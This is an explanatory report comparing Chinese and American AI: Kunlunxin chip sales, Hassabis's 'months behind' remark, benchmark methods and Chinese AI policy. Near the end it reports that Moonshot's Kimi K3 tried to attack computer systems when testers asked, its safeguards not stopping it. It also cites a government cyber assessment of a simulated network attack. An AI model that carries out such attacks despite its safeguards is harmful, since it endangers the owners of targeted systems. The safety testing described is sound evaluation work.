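It isn't yet clear whether those chip sales will reach the forecast 8 billion yuan. Yicai's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026) reports that Baidu's AI cloud infrastructure brought in 8.2 billion yuan in the third quarter alone, 94% more than a year before. That revenue is mostly what customers pay to rent computing, some of it on Nvidia chips, and chip sales aren't listed separately, so the figure doesn't show that Baidu has beaten the forecast.

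Even a real sales figure might not measure demand for Kunlunxin's chips alone, because some buyers may have bought them to get shares in the company. Liu reported in *Baidu’s Chip Unit Asked IPO Investors to Buy Its Semiconductors* that Kunlunxin had asked people who wanted shares to also buy chips worth three to seven times as much. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

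Strong sales in China are weak evidence that a chip is as good as its rivals, because buyers there often couldn't choose those rivals. Washington kept the best Nvidia chips from them, and Beijing discouraged or blocked many of the rest. Kunlunxin could meet JPMorgan's sales forecast even if its chips were still years behind. Meeting it would show that customers can use the chips and that Kunlunxin can get them made in quantity, both of which matter to an investor. But it would be little evidence of how fast the chips are, how much power they need or whether they can train a frontier model.

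TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026), from a firm that takes chips apart, puts the P800's peak speed at 345 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 2.7 times that of the previous Kunlun chip. The firm rates it as comparable to Huawei's Ascend 910B and Nvidia's A100. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and its H200 reaches about 990 trillion on the same measure. Even with Beijing holding back imports, Nvidia's H200 sales to China in one quarter of 2026 were more than twice what JPMorgan expected Kunlunxin to sell in the whole year.

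## Who does the coverage say is ahead, and how does it portray Chinese AI companies and policy?

Chinese developers have kept fairly close to American ones despite having fewer and weaker chips. CNBC's podcast "The Tech Download" opened in January 2026 with an interview with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The main news was his statement that Chinese AI models were perhaps "only a matter of months behind". Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), a third-party summary, names Kharpal and Steve Kovach as the interviewers.

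### The interview with Hassabis

Hassabis thought Chinese models were closer to Western ones than they had seemed a year or two earlier, but he doubted that Chinese laboratories could move past the frontier. Gülen (2026) quotes him at most length in *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*. Hassabis said Chinese laboratories had shown they could catch up, but he had not yet seen evidence that they could "innovate something new, like a new transformer". The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the design behind ChatGPT, Gemini and other large language models.

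Investors who hear only the estimate may conclude that the chip controls have failed and that American companies will soon lose customers, while those who hear only the doubt may expect the next big idea to come from the United States and China to copy it. Headlines emphasised the estimate. Neowin's article quotes the doubt, but its headline, *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models*, presents the estimate as a warning.

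TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) changed the meaning by reporting that China would close the gap within months. A Chinese laboratory that is behind an American one can close the gap only by improving faster. If it reaches in July the level the American one reached in January, and both keep improving at the same speed, it will still be six months behind a year later.

The retellings also disagree about which companies Hassabis praised. TechCentral.ie reports that he pointed to Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu as evidence of China's progress. Gülen mentions the same three as background, without attributing the list to him. Gülen's version is probably closer to the interview because it separates quotations from explanation.

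Hassabis's doubt about Chinese invention applies a very high standard. Most American laboratories would also have failed his test in January 2026, because they were still building on the transformer. Chinese researchers have produced smaller inventions, such as the memory-saving attention method in DeepSeek's V2. Hassabis was speaking figuratively when he said that inventing something was about 100 times harder than copying it.

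He blamed China's lack of breakthroughs mainly on mentality, and described DeepMind as a "modern day Bell Labs", after the American telephone company's research laboratory. This explanation favours his own company and is hard to test. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, had given a more concrete one the week before. According to Gülen, Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American giants within three to five years at under 20%, because the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing infrastructure. The two explanations overlap, because exploratory research uses computing power on ideas that mostly fail, so a laboratory short of chips has good reason to stick to designs that already work.

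### What "ahead" can mean

The country with the best model does not necessarily lead in research, adoption, price or open release. Nvidia's Jensen Huang used a different breakdown in 2025. He put China well ahead on energy, the United States far ahead on chips, and the two close on infrastructure and models.

The quality of research is harder to measure than its quantity. China accounts for 69.7% of the world's AI patent filings and 23.2% of its AI publications, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But the United States leads in high-impact patents, according to Business Today's (2026) report on the same index. A breakthrough like the transformer, which was introduced in a single paper, would not stand out in either count.

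Price comparisons depend on the task. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the US government's AI testing centre, compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek charged less for output text ($3.48 per million tokens against $4.50) but more for input text ($1.74 against $0.75). V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven sets of test questions, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

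Chinese companies have a clearer lead in releasing open models, and they have a strategic reason for doing so. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes American laboratories as betting on computing power and China as organising around open development and rapid deployment. Companies that can download a model for free have one less reason to wait for a better one. But some of the strongest Chinese models are not open. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its own servers, and Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026.

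### Is it still a matter of months?

Analysts measure the gap in months by scoring many models on the same tests and finding how long ago an American model reached the best Chinese model's score. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 144.9 in April 2025, about seven and a half months earlier. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Hassabis's estimate was therefore sound when he made it, though vague.

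Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones can differ by half a year depending on the tests used. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro in April 2026 suggested that it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

CAISI treats models as students and test questions as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of answering correctly is

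pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The method estimates the model abilities and question difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. A model 460 points above V4 Pro would succeed about 93% of the time on a question that V4 Pro answers correctly half the time.

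That average hides large differences between skills. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in contest mathematics, scoring 96% against 99% on one test. On an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% against 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions can leak into its training data, so private tests are usually better evidence. CAISI isn't neutral, because it belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. But it committed to its set of tests in advance, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish.

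In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 restarted the argument over who is ahead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had passed it on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. But Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat the newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 tests in Moonshot's own published results.

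K3 did worse at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. UK AISI had found a smaller gap for earlier open-weight models. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute put V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

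By late 2026 the evidence still suggested that Chinese models were months behind, though probably by more than Axios's headline implied. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, moved most of its index to private questions or answers. The gap between the best open-weight model and the best model overall widened from 3 points to 12, with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 58. Other tests in the index changed at the same time, so the move may not explain all of the increase. A month later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months.

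Expressing gaps in Arena scores as percentages makes Chinese models look closer to the lead, but the percentages mean little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 1527 points in the week to 22 November. Kimi K3, the highest-placed Chinese model, was 22nd with 1488. With a 39-point lead, voters would prefer the Google model about 56% of the time. As a percentage, the lead is about 2.6%, close to the 2.7% in March that led Stanford's index to declare the gap "effectively closed".

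Arena scores are also a poor way to measure how many months apart models are. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had 1503 points, the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about nine months old. Opus 4.6's score is therefore weak evidence that China was at least nine months behind. If voters can't distinguish Anthropic models released about nine months apart, their votes can't show how many months separate Moonshot from Google.

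A week before the Hassabis episode, the fund manager Richard Clode also told CNBC's "The China Connection" that China was probably at "peak relative Chinese AI capability", because better American infrastructure would widen the gap over time. The first months of 2026 didn't support his forecast, as Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed closed ones by only four months on average since January. The autumn results fit the forecast better, although it covered a period of years.

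### Companies other than DeepSeek

After January 2025, DeepSeek was often treated as representative of all Chinese AI, and the list of companies published with the Hassabis interview helped correct that. Alibaba can fund its models from its large online shopping and cloud business. Brookings, an American think tank, reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max entered Arena's separate ranking of AI agents in 18th place in November 2026.

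K3 would have surprised viewers who had heard only of DeepSeek, but Moonshot, the start-up behind it, already had a strong record. Its Kimi K2 Thinking came out eight months earlier, in November 2025, and CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though still behind the leading American models.

Baidu is missing from the list, although it launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, before most Chinese rivals. The CNBC report on Baidu that other publishers picked up in November 2025 was about its chips and gives little indication of how good its models are.

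Kharpal's on-stage interview with James Peng, the chief executive of Pony.ai, covered a different kind of AI, the kind that drives taxis. Rankings of language models do not show whether the company's driverless taxis are safe. Comparing Pony.ai with an American company such as Waymo would require figures for how far each company's cars drive with nobody at the wheel, their accident rates and the cost of a ride.

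### State plans and rules

The Chinese government's main AI policy promotes use of the technology. Kong and Li (2026), in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, trace the "AI+ Initiative" to the government's 2024 work report. The recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) then took it up, aiming to put AI into every sector of the economy. Gong Ke, a Chinese professor, told a panel in January 2026 that the plan favoured adoption over building artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. He gave targets of 70% penetration for AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *China’s AI+ Economy* (2026). Even if these targets are met, actual use could be lower, because a company that installs an agent to satisfy an official may hardly use it.

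Beijing also regulates AI, with rules for recommendation algorithms introduced in 2022 and for deepfakes and generative AI in 2023. NDTV's *China Artificial Intelligence* lists draft rules from December 2025 on AI systems that behave like people. Kharpal's reporting on these rules is impossible to assess without the articles.

### The race framing

Seeing AI development as a race makes sense of the chip controls, Beijing's wish to do without Nvidia and the way share prices react to a new Chinese model. *China Fires Back at AI Slowdown Proposal Ahead of Trump-Xi Meeting* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that in September 2026, shortly before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, China rejected calls from American AI leaders to slow development. The idea of a race also helps explain that decision, because a country that believes it is behind will suspect that a pause would keep it there.

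But the US and China may not be pursuing the same goal. Neowin's article on Hassabis assumes that both governments want to reach AGI first, which is hard to reconcile with Gong's description of the AI+ plan. Grace Shao, a former CNBC journalist, argues in Analyse Asia's *The Truth About China's Generative AI Revolution Nobody Talks About* that China's approach is pragmatic and not an arms race. The economist Diana Choyleva takes a middle position in *China is betting on spreading AI* (Choyleva, 2026), writing that China is pursuing both frontier models and wide deployment, and that deployment may matter more for the rest of Asia.

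Measuring the gap in months can also mislead people who want time for safety work. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Part of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and part comes from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would gain less and less from distillation. A six-month gap could therefore change in very different ways during a slowdown, depending on how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader.

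Other publishers tend to leave out safety when they retell such stories. According to Stellar Moments, Hassabis talked to Kharpal and Kovach about people misusing AI and about keeping increasingly independent agents under control. Gülen, Neowin and TechCentral.ie all omitted this and kept the remarks about China. CNBC's interview evidently covered safety, so these omissions are not evidence against CNBC.

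After visiting a conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) covered Chinese work on AI safety and governance, as well as chips and open models, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) described the US and Chinese governments as competing over models, chips and supply chains while also exploring ways to manage the risks. They have a practical reason to talk, because when British and American testers asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 to attack computer systems, its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and Moonshot was about to let anyone download it.
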